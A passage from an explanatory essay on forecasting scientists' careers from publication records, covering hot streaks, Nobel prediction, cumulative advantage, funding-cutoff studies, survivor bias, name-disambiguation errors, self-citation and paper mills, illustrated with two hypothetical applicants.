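Streaks began at random points, so the biggest paper still falls at random and the random-impact rule still holds. The forecast does change after a big paper appears, because papers published near it are more likely to be big than those published further away. This is hard to use in practice. Liu and colleagues fitted the streaks to past careers using ten years of citations for each paper, which nobody has while a streak is under way. The biggest paper was also about as likely to come before the second biggest as after it, so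 a hit doesn't show whether a streak is starting or ending. If a hit comes halfway through a four-year streak, the streak will end two years later, before a three-year citation count is complete.

A later test supports the idea that single hits are randomly timed, but not that streaks are. In *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science*, Higashide, Miura and colleagues (2024) studied 100,000 researchers who had each published more than 30 papers over more than 20 years. They counted a streak whenever at least three of any five consecutive papers were among the researcher's own top 10% by citations, and 35% of the researchers had one. Some of these streaks will be coincidences, since random order alone would produce at least one in about a quarter of 100-paper careers.

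Streaks were more common early and late in a career than in the middle, and shuffling the papers removed this pattern. It may partly reflect who stays in research, since an early streak probably helps people get a permanent job. Higashide and colleagues also suspect that the 3.7-year duration is an artefact, because Liu and colleagues' model uses a moving average over at least five papers, which can make one big hit look like a streak. This criticism doesn't affect the finding that the top two papers are often neighbours, because that finding doesn't rely on smoothing.

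In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, some of the same team (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) looked for what comes before a streak. They sorted each scientist's papers into topics by their shared references, then measured how evenly the papers in a period were spread across topics. The score is 0 if all the papers are on one topic and 1 if each is on a different one. Scientists tended to work on unusually varied topics before a streak and to concentrate on a few topics during it.

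A streak was 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin when a researcher moved from varied work to focused work. That is a relative increase, so a 10% chance would become about 12%. Streaks were less likely than usual after variety without later focus, or focus without earlier variety. It is unclear whether focus leads to streaks or results from them, because a scientist who has just had a big success has a good reason to stay on that topic. Higashide and colleagues likewise found that papers in a streak covered fewer topics, usually ones the researcher had worked on before. In 65% of streaks, the same co-author appeared on at least three of the five papers, so some streaks may be one discovery written up several times. For a panel, a recent change from variety to focus is at most a small point in a candidate's favour.

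### Ranking Nobel laureates and predicting them

Sinatra and colleagues tested Q against Nobel Prizes, a measure of breakthroughs that doesn't come from citation data. They ranked their physicists by Q and by several other measures, then checked how high the Nobel laureates placed. Q did best, followed by total citations, the h-index and the citations of the best paper, which did about equally well. The number of papers did worst. When the list ranked by Q was long enough to include every laureate, it included only about 25% of the other physicists.

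But laureates are so rare that 25% of the other physicists is a much larger group. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, Simkin (2020) measured the published graphs and estimated that the sample had 25 laureates and about 2,890 other physicists.

| Physicists with the highest Q | Laureates among them | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3 | 27% |
| 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 51 | 10 | 20% |
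| 759 | 25 | 3% |

Physicists with a high Q were much more likely than others to have won a Nobel Prize, although the one with the highest Q had not. Of the top 25 by Q, 20% were laureates, more than 20 times the 0.9% share in the whole sample. Simkin undersells the ranking when he concludes, from a correlation of 0.19 between being in the top 25 and having a prize, that Q has little to do with quality. Because the sample also had 25 laureates, that correlation is the 20% of the top 25 who had won minus the 0.7% of the other physicists who had. Nor does the result show that a high Q mostly reflects a talent for marketing, as he suggests, because a committee that can honour at most three people a year has to pass over a lot of excellent work.

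Still, picking out known winners is easier than naming future ones. The ranking used citations from whole careers, some of which the prize itself may have brought. Gingras and Wallace (2008), in *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*, found a modest effect of this kind for 1901 to 1945, when laureates' citation ranks fell more slowly after the prize than they had risen before it. Sinatra and colleagues reduced the problem by repeating the test with Q calculated from early careers, and Q again did best. But they were still sorting people whose prizes they already knew. A real forecast has to name people in advance, set a deadline and count everyone on the list who hasn't won by then.

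The company Clarivate comes closer to this. Each year it names "Citation Laureates", researchers it considers to be of Nobel class based on citation analysis and expert judgement. By October 2025, 89 of them had won a Nobel Prize, including six that year, according to Clarivate (2025). Clarivate has named more than 450 people since 2002, so just under 20% have won. That is an excellent rate for so rare a prize, but the predictions have no deadline. The rate also combines people who have been eligible for two decades with recent additions, such as the 22 named in September 2026, who are listed in *Clarivate names 22 Citation Laureates for 2026* (Research Information, 2026).

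Citations used to be a better guide to who would win a Nobel Prize. Gingras and Wallace compared 330 laureates in physics and chemistry with the 500 most-cited scientists in each field and year. In the first half of the twentieth century, many winners were among the 20 or 50 most cited just before their prize. After the 1970s, most were outside the top 500. Both fields had grown and split into specialties, and the physics committee seemed to spread its prizes among them, including some whose papers get few citations. The 2001 physics prize went to Eric Cornell, Wolfgang Ketterle and Carl Wieman for work done only six years earlier, when all three ranked very low in citations across the field. *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009) adds a simpler reason, which is that many scientists who never win are cited as much as those who do, or more.

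### Papers recognised late

Nobel forecasts also fail when they use publications from the wrong years. *Citation network centrality* (2019) proposed candidates for the physics prize, starting from a list of highly cited researchers. None of the 2019 winners was on that list, because it covered papers from 2006 to 2016 and the winners' main work dated from the 1990s or earlier. The average gap between a discovery and its physics prize is around 12 years and has been growing.

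Some papers, which bibliometricians call "sleeping beauties", get few citations for many years and then a great many. Suppose a paper has 15 citations after ten years and 400 after twenty. It is ordinary in a ten-year count, so it adds little to its author's Q and can't be the biggest paper in a test of the random-impact rule. Such papers matter more for forecasting breakthroughs than for forecasting averages, because early citations are a particularly poor guide to which papers end up most cited.

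A longer citation window would catch more of the papers that succeed late, but a twenty-year count for Ana's 2022 papers won't be complete until 2042. Forecasting breakthroughs within a fixed window is more practical, though this leaves out papers that succeed later. A panel that wants to know whether Ana has already written such a paper will have to ask specialists to read her work.

### What better data could and couldn't remove

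Some of the uncertainty about breakthroughs may come from missing information, and some may remain however much anyone knows. The model's "luck" includes both, because it covers everything the author's usual level doesn't explain, including the quality of the idea, the timing of the paper, and accidents such as who read it first.

Authors seem to know part of what the record leaves out. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) used authors' rankings of their own submissions to ICML 2023, a machine-learning conference. Over the next 16 months, the papers that authors had ranked higher received significantly more citations than those ranked lower, among both accepted and rejected papers. Since each author was comparing their own papers, a difference in Q can't explain the result. At least some of the "luck" was therefore predictable once the paper existed, but a hiring panel has to decide before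 the papers are written.

Expert judgement doesn't always predict which papers will be influential. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared 74 winners of best-paper awards at leading AI conferences with 370 other papers from the same conferences and years. It estimated how much each paper had influenced later work and found that the winners did not reliably have a high influence. The award committees may have valued something else, or the papers' influence may have been impossible to predict.

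Experiments can show that some uncertainty would remain even if we knew quality perfectly. Ibrahim and Zaki cite one by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) on cultural markets, in which the size of a hit was unpredictable even when quality was fixed. Researchers can run such a market several times and see how much the results differ. Nobody can rerun Ana's career, so this remaining uncertainty is much harder to measure in scientific careers.

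Xu and colleagues distinguish the accuracy that current methods have reached from the highest accuracy any method could reach. R² measures only the first, so a low R² doesn't show how much predictions could improve. Suppose publication records predict the citations of new papers with an R² of 0.15 in two fields. Asking specialists to read the drafts might raise it to 0.5 in one field, while no further information would help in the other.

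For rare events, R² can also be low when the forecast is as good as it could be. Suppose a forecaster knows every Q for the 1,000 physicists and gives each person exactly the right chance of a 200-citation paper under the model. The R² would be only about 0.08, because almost everyone has a small chance and luck decides which few succeed. To find out whether the remaining uncertainty is reducible, forecasters have to add new information, such as specialists' opinions of work in progress, and test the new forecasts on later papers. Better forecasts would show that some of the uncertainty was reducible, but if the forecasts don't improve, the uncertainty may be irreducible or the forecasters may have added the wrong information.

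## Whether early success causes later success

Researchers who publish many papers or well-cited papers early in their careers tend to keep doing so. One explanation is that researchers differ in lasting ways, such as ability, energy or skill in choosing problems. Another is *cumulative advantage*, in which success makes further success more likely. For example, a grant pays for equipment and assistants, and a known name attracts readers, so a researcher can pull ahead of a colleague who started level. DiPrete and Eirich, in *Cumulative Advantage as a Mechanism for Inequality*, describe cumulative advantage as a favourable position that becomes a resource for further gains, but note that sociologists use the term in several senses.

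A panel that only wants to predict who will publish most can use researchers' past records whether or not early success causes later success. But a funder that wants to know how much a grant will change someone's career has to know the effect of early success itself.

### The Matthew effect

In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. This happens mainly with joint papers, where readers remember the famous name, and when two people make the same discovery independently. One physicist said that when he was unknown, it irritated him to see famous people get credit for ideas he had also had, and that once he was famous, he suspected he was getting credit for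 other people's ideas. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have are given more and those who lack lose even what they have.

Merton also argued that recognition brings better facilities, which let honoured scientists do more research. Early luck could then change what a scientist later produces as well as how much credit they get. The interviews make this believable, but they can't show how large the effect is.

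Merton's essay also suggests a way to measure the effect of early success. The French Academy has only 40 seats, so it left out Descartes, Molière and Proust, who Merton said occupied "the 41st chair". If people of equal merit fall on either side of such a cut-off, any later difference between them should come from the honour itself.

### How both explanations can fit the same record

*A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (Derek de Solla Price, 1976) models the idea that success breeds success with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red is a success, and the player puts the ball back with an extra red one. Drawing black ends the game. After n successes, the urn has n + 1 red balls and one black, so the chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That chance is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two.

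Suppose 600 researchers have careers like this, where drawing a red ball means publishing a paper and drawing the black ball ends the career. Half of them (300) publish a first paper, two-thirds of those (200) publish a second, and three-quarters of those (150) publish a third.

Now suppose that success helps nobody. Each of the 600 has a fixed chance, p, of publishing another paper before leaving research, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone with chance p has a probability of pⁿ of publishing at least n papers. The average of pⁿ over everyone is

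∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1),

which is exactly the share that reaches n papers in Price's model.

| Papers so far | Researchers who get this far | Share of them who publish another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 300 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 200 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 150 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 120 | 5/6 |

The table describes both populations. With cumulative advantage, each researcher's chance of publishing another paper rises with every paper. With fixed chances, researchers with low chances drop out early, so those who remain have higher chances on average. In both cases the share of researchers with exactly n papers is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is close to Lotka's inverse-square law for large n. A fit to that law is therefore not evidence for cumulative advantage.

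The match also holds for careers that last many years. Suppose each researcher publishes at a fixed rate, and the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two papers a year, so many researchers are slow and a few are very fast. Among those with n papers after t years, the average rate is (n + 1)/(t + 0.5) papers a year. Someone with ten papers after five years, like Ana or Ben, should average 11/5.5 = 2 papers a year from then on, and someone with 20 papers after five years should average 3.8.

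In a population with cumulative advantage, everyone could start out identical, with a publication rate that always equals (n + 1)/(t + 0.5), so that it jumps with each paper and drifts down in between. This population would produce the same mix of careers as the one with fixed rates, down to the dates of the papers. No one could tell from publication records alone, however many they had, which population the records came from, and the forecast for Ana would be the same in both.

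In the study of software careers described earlier, Ibrahim and Zaki tested whether the similarity between projects fades with distance. This test can detect an advantage that wears off, but it can't distinguish a permanent advantage from a stable personal factor. A stable Q could likewise reflect either one.

Success that some people get by chance would separate the explanations. If a coin toss gave some of the 600 newcomers a first paper, their chance of another would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 under cumulative advantage, but stay at 1/2 on average if each person's chances were fixed.

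### Inequality and career age

Sociologists first looked for cumulative advantage in the gap between the most and least productive scientists, which they expected to widen over their careers. *Productivity Differences Among Scientists* (Allison and Stewart, 1974) compared scientists of different career ages in a single survey. Among chemists, physicists and mathematicians, inequality in output rose strongly with career age. The rise was closely associated with changes in how much time different scientists spent on research. Success may have kept some of them doing research, but others may simply have moved into administration.

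A single survey also can't separate the effect of age from differences between generations. Allison, Long and Krauze (1982), in *Cumulative Advantage and Inequality in Science*, therefore followed cohorts of biochemists and chemists over time. Inequality rose for publications but not for citations to all of a scientist's earlier papers. They also showed mathematically that cumulative advantage doesn't necessarily increase inequality, but does if success builds faster for some people than for others.

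The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the example with yearly rates, the Gini index for total papers falls from 0.60 after one year to 0.52 after five in the population where each paper raises its author's rate. Whether inequality rises or falls is therefore not a reliable test for cumulative advantage.

The gap doesn't widen everywhere, either. In *Scientific productivity and accumulative advantage*, Mittermeir and Knorr analysed a 1974 survey of 4,057 scientists in six European countries. Among those who had published in the previous three years, the Gini index rose from 0.25 for the least experienced to 0.35 after six or seven years, then fell to 0.30 for the most experienced. They suggest the American result may partly reflect the 11% of Allison and Stewart's sample who were no longer doing research.

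### Dutch applicants on either side of a funding line

When a funder ranks applicants and funds as many as it can afford, those just above and just below the cutoff are usually almost equally good, and slightly different reviewers might have swapped them. Which of them get funded is therefore close to a coin toss, so if their later careers differ, the grant is the likely cause. Statisticians call this comparison a *regression discontinuity design*.

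*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch programme that gave early-career grants of €250,000 to researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. It compared winners ranked in the two places just above the funding line with losers ranked in the two places just below it.

| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
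| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Over the next eight years, applicants ranked just above the cutoff for an early grant received about €180,000 more from four major Dutch and European grant schemes than those ranked just below it. The winners' total was more than twice the losers', even without counting the early grant itself. Applicants in neighbouring places elsewhere in the ranking didn't differ significantly in later funding, so small differences in merit are an unlikely explanation for the gap.

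Part of the gap in mid-career grants arose because the early losers applied for them less often, although they were no more likely than the winners to have left academia or moved abroad. Those who did apply also won less often, at 25% compared with 44% for the early winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant, which would have closed just under a third of the gap.

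The winners' higher success rate doesn't seem to come from better publication records. Bol and colleagues found no difference in papers, citations or h-index after the award between applicants just above and just below the funding line. The earlier grant may have impressed reviewers or given the winners more time to write a good proposal, but comparing these two groups can't separate the explanations.

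### Near misses at the National Institutes of Health

Losing a grant may also have benefits, if it makes people work harder or rethink their plans. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared 561 junior scientists who scored just above the funding line for R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who scored just below it. They had applied between 1990 and 2005 for grants worth $1.3 million over five years on average. The two groups were alike on all ten characteristics the researchers checked, including earlier papers and citations.

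A year later, the share of near misses still active in the NIH system, meaning that they applied for or received NIH grants at some later point, was about 11 percentage points lower than the share of near winners. The near misses who stayed published about as many papers as the near winners who stayed, but 16.1% of their papers over the next five years were in the top 5% of their field and year by citations, compared with 13.3% for the near winners. The gap was similar in the following five years.

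One objection is that rejection may screen out the weaker near misses, which would raise the average of those who stay even if nobody improved. Suppose each group has 50 researchers with one highly cited paper in five and 50 with one in twenty, and they all publish equally often. In each group, 12.5% of papers are highly cited. If 25 of the weaker researchers leave one group, its share rises to 15%.

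Wang and colleagues replied that the near misses and near winners who stayed had similar records before the decision. They also removed the near winners who went on to publish the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, until both groups had lost the same share of people. This raised the near winners' rate of highly cited papers, but the near misses still had a higher one.

That is a strong answer if losing can only drive people out, because every near miss who stayed would then also have stayed after winning. It is weaker if some good researchers apply again only because they lost. A scientist who wins a large grant may not need another from the same funder for years, while an equally good scientist who just missed has to try again. The comparison would then leave out strong near winners who never reapplied, and removing the weakest near winners doesn't correct for that.

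### Repeating both tests at six funders

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (2025) repeated both tests on 109,624 applications to six funders, three in Canada and one each in Austria, Luxembourg and the UK. Overall, 26% of people who won early-career funding later won funding from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% for winners and 18% for the rest. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from existing differences between the applicants.

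The effect near the funding cutoff is much smaller than the Dutch one, with an estimated probability of about 9% that it is in the opposite direction. It also varied by funder. In Luxembourg, 46% of near winners won later funding, compared with 14% of near misses, but the funder there actively encourages follow-up applications. At Canada's main health research funder, the near misses did better, although chance could explain the difference.

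A statistical model covering all the applicants provides stronger evidence. It estimates each person's underlying quality from their citations and review scores, then compares funded and unfunded people of equal quality. An applicant of average quality had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning and a 29% chance after losing. Earlier funding didn't raise later review scores, so the advantage came mainly from applying more often.

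The evidence for the setback effect was weaker. Among applicants near the funding line who applied again five years later, the losers' papers in between averaged 6.35 times the normal number of citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for the winners'. The difference disappeared when the analysis included everyone near the line, whether or not they reapplied. The losers who would later reapply also had slightly better-cited papers before the decision (4.79 against 4.24), though this gap could be due to chance. When the period was ten years instead of five, there was no setback effect for any funder.

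A simulation also showed how the removal test can fail. Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 losers of equal talent. Twenty winners reapply, regardless of how well cited they are, but only the ten best-cited losers do. The test then removes the ten weakest of the twenty winners to make the numbers equal. The remaining ten winners average about the 74th percentile of the original 100 winners, and the ten losers average about the 95th percentile of the original 100 losers, so the losers look much better even though rejection didn't improve them.

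The reviewers, whose reports *eLife* published with the study, found the evidence for the Matthew effect convincing. One thought the study should argue even more strongly against the setback effect, because the effect seemed to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund. Another asked why the main analysis covered five years when the ten-year result was different, and suggested that winners may get fewer citations at first because many early-career grants require them to start a new line of research. Reviewers also had doubts about the model, which leaves out factors such as the growth of new fields.

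The study followed people within only one funder, so a rejected applicant who moved abroad and won a grant there would count as someone who never reapplied. This would exaggerate the Matthew effect. Even so, selection now looks like a better explanation for the near misses' success than any benefit from rejection. Rejected applicants who reapply may still be likely to do well.

### A major appointment and the papers written before it

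Grants change both a scientist's reputation and their resources. To isolate the effect of reputation, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang studied papers that scientists had published before winning a major honour (*Matthew*, working paper 2012, journal article 2014). Later funding could not improve those papers, so any extra citations would have to come from a change in how readers saw them.

The honour was appointment as an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US research foundation. They tried to match each paper by a future investigator with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not the appointment. The two papers had to come from the same journal and year, have about the same number of authors, and have almost the same citation history up to the appointment. They found matches for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

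On average, citations rose slightly in the first year after the appointment, but the gain then faded. Papers that were at least two years old hardly benefited. The effect was clearest for papers published the year before the appointment, which received about 24 more citations over ten years than the matched papers' average of 68. That would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

For those recent papers, the gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on newer topics and for less well-known scientists. This fits the idea that readers rely on an author's reputation when they are unsure about the work.

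However, the matching is weakest for the papers with the largest gain, because a paper from the year before the appointment had less than a year of citations to match on. The selection committee may have recognised important work that its citation count did not yet reflect, in which case some of the 24 citations would have come without the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues checked that members of the scientific elite, from which the committee is drawn, were not producing the gain by citing the papers themselves, but this doesn't rule out good judgement by the committee.

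Papers written after the appointment give a less clear picture. They received about 12% more citations than papers by similar scientists without the appointment, but more than a third of that advantage disappeared when the comparison was between papers in the same journal. The rest could come from reputation, better resources, or the committee's skill in choosing people who were about to do their best work. (MIT News gives 12% as the gain for papers written before the appointment, which doesn't match the working paper.)

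### Why the effects differ

These results are compatible if funding and research performance are treated as separate kinds of success. A grant can raise later funding without improving research, because later funding depends on who applies and on what reviewers think of their CVs. The Dutch winners gained a great deal of funding even though their publication records didn't improve relative to those of non-winners.

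Readers deciding whether to cite an existing paper can judge it for themselves. They learn little about a paper they have known for three years when the author wins an honour, but the honour may lead them to look at one that has just appeared. Reputation has more influence on a grant panel, which has to judge work that doesn't exist yet.

The quality of later research depends on what a scientist does with the money and time. A grant might pay for an ambitious experiment, or it might commit the winner to a plan that turns out badly. Unsuccessful applicants may find money elsewhere, so the comparison is often between two sources of funding rather than between funding and none. In the NIH study, applicants who narrowly missed a grant received $0.27 million less per person from the NIH over the first five years than narrow winners did. That gap was much smaller than the average grant, and it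 closed over the next five years.

All the funding-line comparisons also describe only applicants near the line. A grant could matter less to an applicant at the top of the ranking, who may have several other offers. An applicant near the bottom might gain a great deal or waste the money. The model in the six-funder study covers all the applicants, but its results depend on the assumption that their quality was measured well enough.

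### Prediction and the benefit of a grant

A good forecast of output doesn't show who would benefit most from support. Suppose one applicant will write 15 papers in the next five years with or without a grant, and another will write 10 with a grant and 6 without. A perfect forecast ranks the first applicant higher, but only the second would write more papers because of the grant. To predict the benefit, a funder needs evidence on what similar people did with and without grants, which a publication record can't provide. Whether a panel should choose people by expected output or by expected benefit is a separate question.

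Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. Suppose a funder awards early grants using a formula that selects at random between equally good applicants. If the Dutch figures apply, 26% of those selected will later win a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the rest. Anyone checking the forecasts would conclude that the formula can identify people who are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the rest, even though it selected them at random. A fairer check would be to test whether the formula's scores also predict success within each group, those who won the early grant and those who didn't.

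The same problem affects forecasts that use real information. If panels give posts and money to people with many citations, those people will have more opportunities to publish, and citations will predict success better than if panels ignored them. The forecast's accuracy then depends partly on how panels behave. For example, if the Dutch funder persuaded more of the applicants who narrowly missed an early grant to apply again, an early grant would become a weaker predictor of later funding, even though the applicants were no different.

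## When a record misleads

A carefully made forecast can still fail. The study behind it may have left people out, or the record may reflect a team, a workplace or a way of writing papers that has since changed. A panel can check for most of these problems before relying on a forecast.

### People missing from the data

Many studies of research careers use survivor samples, which leave out people who quit early. Kwiek and Szymula acknowledge the resulting "success bias" in their productivity deciles. To see how large it can be, suppose 1,000 people start publishing in the same year, 100 of them are prolific from the start, and 400 of the 1,000 are still publishing ten years later. If all 100 prolific people are among those 400, they make up 25% of the survivor sample, compared with 10% of the original group.

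| | Started | Still publishing | Prolific ten years later | Share of those still publishing | Share of all who started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific at the start | 100 | 70 | 35 | 50% | 35% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 330 | 33 | 10% | 4% |

A study of the 400 survivors would report that half of the prolific starters stayed prolific. A panel choosing among the original 1,000 should expect only 35%, because 30 of the 100 prolific starters stopped publishing. The survivor sample also understates the value of a strong start. Prolific starters were five times as likely as the others to be prolific later among survivors, but more than nine times as likely among all 1,000, because a larger share of the others had stopped publishing.

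In *Quantifying attrition in science*, the largest recent count of departures from science, Kwiek and Szymula (2024) followed 142,776 scientists from 38 countries who first published in 2000 and 232,843 who first published in 2010. In the older cohort, about a third had stopped publishing after 5 years, half after 10 and two-thirds after 19. After nine years, 41.4% of the women and 42.4% of the men in the younger cohort were still publishing, compared with 51.5% of the women and 56.7% of the men in the older one.

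Ana and Ben have already been publishing for five years. In the 2010 cohort, about 64% were still publishing at year five and 42% at year nine, so about a third of those who reached year five had stopped by year nine. Whichever finalist gets the job will probably have better odds than that, since many people leave research because they can't find a post.

The recent figures probably overstate how many researchers have left. Kwiek and Szymula count people as having left if their last paper appeared in 2018 or earlier, and their data end in 2022. Someone who last published in 2018 therefore had only four years to reappear, compared with 14 for someone who last published in 2008. The effect seems to show in their tables, where the share of men in the 2000 cohort leaving each year fell to about 4.4% by years 12 to 14, then rose to 7.2% in year 19, at the end of the period. The 2010 cohort was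 then in its ninth year, so some of the difference between the cohorts may reflect unfinished breaks in publishing.

The answer also depends on who counts as a researcher. Kwiek and Szymula required at least two papers. Thelwall and Fairclough (2020) found in *All downhill from the PhD?* that an average of about 70,000 people a year in the US published one journal article and no others, even excluding large teams. At the University of Maribor in Slovenia, only about 20% of authors were still publishing five years after their first paper, according to *Resilience and Volatility in Academic Publishing* (2025). A panel assessing applicants with ten papers each shouldn't use a figure that includes students who wrote only one.

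An entry rule that depends on the future, such as a minimum career length, is a sign of a survivor sample. Kwiek and Roszka started with people who were already associate professors and looked back, so their sample is missing assistant professors who never reached that rank. A study that follows people forwards can also have an incomplete sample. For example, the Italian study of top professors kept only those still on a university's staff in 2012.

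### Breaks that look like low output

If Ana spent one of her five years on parental leave, she wrote her ten papers in four working years, or 2.5 a year. The forecast for the next five years then rises from 10 papers to 12 or 13. The leave may be hard to find in her publication list, because papers she had already submitted came out while she was away and the drop came later. The panel should ask for the dates of any leave and subtract that time from the five years, even if her publications dropped in a different year.

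Studies disagree about how long a break from publishing must last to count as a departure. *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology* (2025) counts researchers as having left after five years without a paper. Chakraborty, Jana and Gayen (2026), in *Bridging Through Absence*, look for gaps of three years or more. A researcher who resumes publishing after a four-year gap is therefore a "comeback" in the second study, but is not counted as having left in the first.

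Chakraborty and colleagues found 1,425 such comebacks among 113,637 early-career researchers. Paper counts and the h-index barely helped to predict who would return. Given one person who came back and one who didn't, a model using those measures would pick the right one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own model reached 97%, partly because it used the irregularity of each person's publication dates. If those dates include papers published after the return, they already show who came back. In any case, an applicant with a gap has already come back, so the panel only needs to know how fast they work when they are working.

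### Merged and split names

Databases use algorithms to sort papers into author profiles, and the algorithms make mistakes. If one merges two people with the same name, the profile shows a single researcher with the output of both. If it splits one person in two, each profile looks like a short career. If Ben's four most-cited papers ended up in a second profile, the first would show six papers and an h-index of 5 instead of 8. A split can also make it look as if a researcher has stopped publishing, because the old profile stops when the new one starts.

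Thelwall and Fairclough suspect that profiles are least reliable early in a career, when people move often. They also checked 100 researchers whose first paper their method dated to 2001. The database contained an earlier paper for 21 of them, in one case from 1967. Comparing researchers of the same career age would put those 21 in the wrong group.

Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, guarded against such errors by building each record twice, once from Scopus and once from OpenAlex, and keeping only authors for whom the two databases agreed on the year of the first paper and on nearly all the papers. This works for a large study, although it discards many real people. With two finalists, the panel can compare each profile with the CV. Papers in unrelated fields or simultaneous posts in distant cities suggest a merger. A profile that opens with a burst of mature work suggests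 a split.

### When the setting changes

Even a complete and correct record may depend heavily on where the researcher worked. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) studied 2,453 early-career computer science professors in the US and Canada. They compared matched professors to separate the effect of where people had trained from the effect of where they now worked. The prestige of a professor's current department predicted how much they published, but the prestige of their doctoral department did not. Citations depended on the prestige of both departments.

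The working environment also predicted output better than prestigious departments' hiring or retention of the most productive people did. But researchers weren't assigned to these jobs at random, and hiring committees may have noticed promise that isn't in the data.

Kwiek and Szymula found a similar pattern among older scientists. In eight disciplines, working at one of the 200 most research-intensive institutions raised the odds of top-decile output late in a career by 30% to 50%. For someone in the top decile at mid-career, 40% higher odds would raise the chance from about 54% to 62%. Part of this difference may exist because productive scientists get jobs at such institutions, since the study assigned each scientist the institution that appeared most often over their whole career.

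Moving to a less prestigious institution may affect a researcher's citations more than moving to a more prestigious one. Thelwall and Fairclough cite a 2014 study by Deville and colleagues in which physicists' average citations fell after a move down but did not rise after a move up. The best evidence about an individual is an earlier move. If Ben kept up his rate of publishing when he changed laboratories, the rate is probably due to him rather than the laboratory. If all ten papers come from one well-equipped laboratory, the panel can't tell which is responsible, and should ask what equipment and staff he would need to continue.

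### When the team changes

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the collaborators of 112 leading life scientists who died while still active. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. A drop that small would rarely change a hiring decision. But a recent student could depend far more on one famous supervisor than these collaborators did, since many of them were established scientists with other people to work with.

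A panel can test whether a record depends on a senior co-author by removing the papers they share. Suppose Ben wrote seven of his ten papers with his former supervisor. The other three are too few to give a reliable average, so the panel will have to read them and ask what Ben contributed to the seven. It should also ask whether the collaboration will continue. If it will, the panel can keep the seven papers in the forecast, though it will then be forecasting the pair's work.

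### When the topic changes

Researchers who move to a distant topic keep their reputation but can no longer use much of their expertise. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured the distance of each move by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those its author had cited before. Across millions of papers, the further authors moved, the fewer citations their new papers received. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most-cited 5% of their field and year, compared with about 2% of the most distant.

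If Ana writes nine papers and each has a 7% chance of reaching the top 5%, she has a 48% chance that at least one will. If each has a 2% chance, hers is 17%. People might change topic because their old work was going badly, which would exaggerate the penalty for changing. But Hill and colleagues also found this penalty when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew researchers into new areas.

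If an applicant's research plan cites almost nothing that their papers cite, their citation record comes mostly from a topic they are leaving. The panel should then lower its citation forecast and widen its range. It may still prefer the new topic, since a field needs researchers who are willing to change topics.

### Self-citation and bought authorship

The h-index is easy to raise with a few well-placed citations. Ben's is 8, and he could raise it to 9 with four self-citations, one to his paper with eight citations and three to the paper with six. He could include all four in three new papers. His total citation count would rise by less than 4%, so the change would be hard to notice in that total.

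Most self-citation is innocent, because people build on their own work. A 2019 *Nature* article, *Hundreds of extreme self-citing scientists revealed in new database*, covered a database of about 100,000 highly cited researchers. The median researcher got 12.7% of their citations from themselves or their co-authors, but at least 250 got more than half that way. A panel can recount each record without these citations and see whether the applicants' ranking changes. A high share of self-citations needs an explanation, which may only be that the specialty is tiny.

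Self-citation also favours people who stay in research, since their later papers cite their earlier ones. Thelwall and Fairclough followed 5,825 US researchers who first published in 2001 and were still publishing at least 15 years later. Citations to their papers started above the US average and ended below it, falling especially sharply for the last papers. Part of that fall may be because researchers had written fewer later papers that could cite their last ones, so a drop in citations to someone's newest papers does not necessarily mean their work is getting worse.

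A publication record may not reflect a researcher's own work at all if they bought authorship. Some companies sell places in a paper's author list, so the buyer gains a publication without doing any research. Abalkina (2023), in *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill*, matched more than 400 papers to offers from one Russian seller, with authors in at least 39 countries. Such a record could still predict more papers if the researcher keeps buying authorship. Warning signs include co-authors who have never otherwise worked together and a run of papers on unconnected subjects. Asking the applicant how they did the work is a better test than counting papers or citations.

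### Longer author lists

Honest publication records have also changed over time. Leibel compared researchers who started publishing in 1996–1999 with those who started in 2011–2014, counting each person's papers over their first ten years.

| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output after sharing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials science | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environmental science | +39% | +46% | −4% |
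| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

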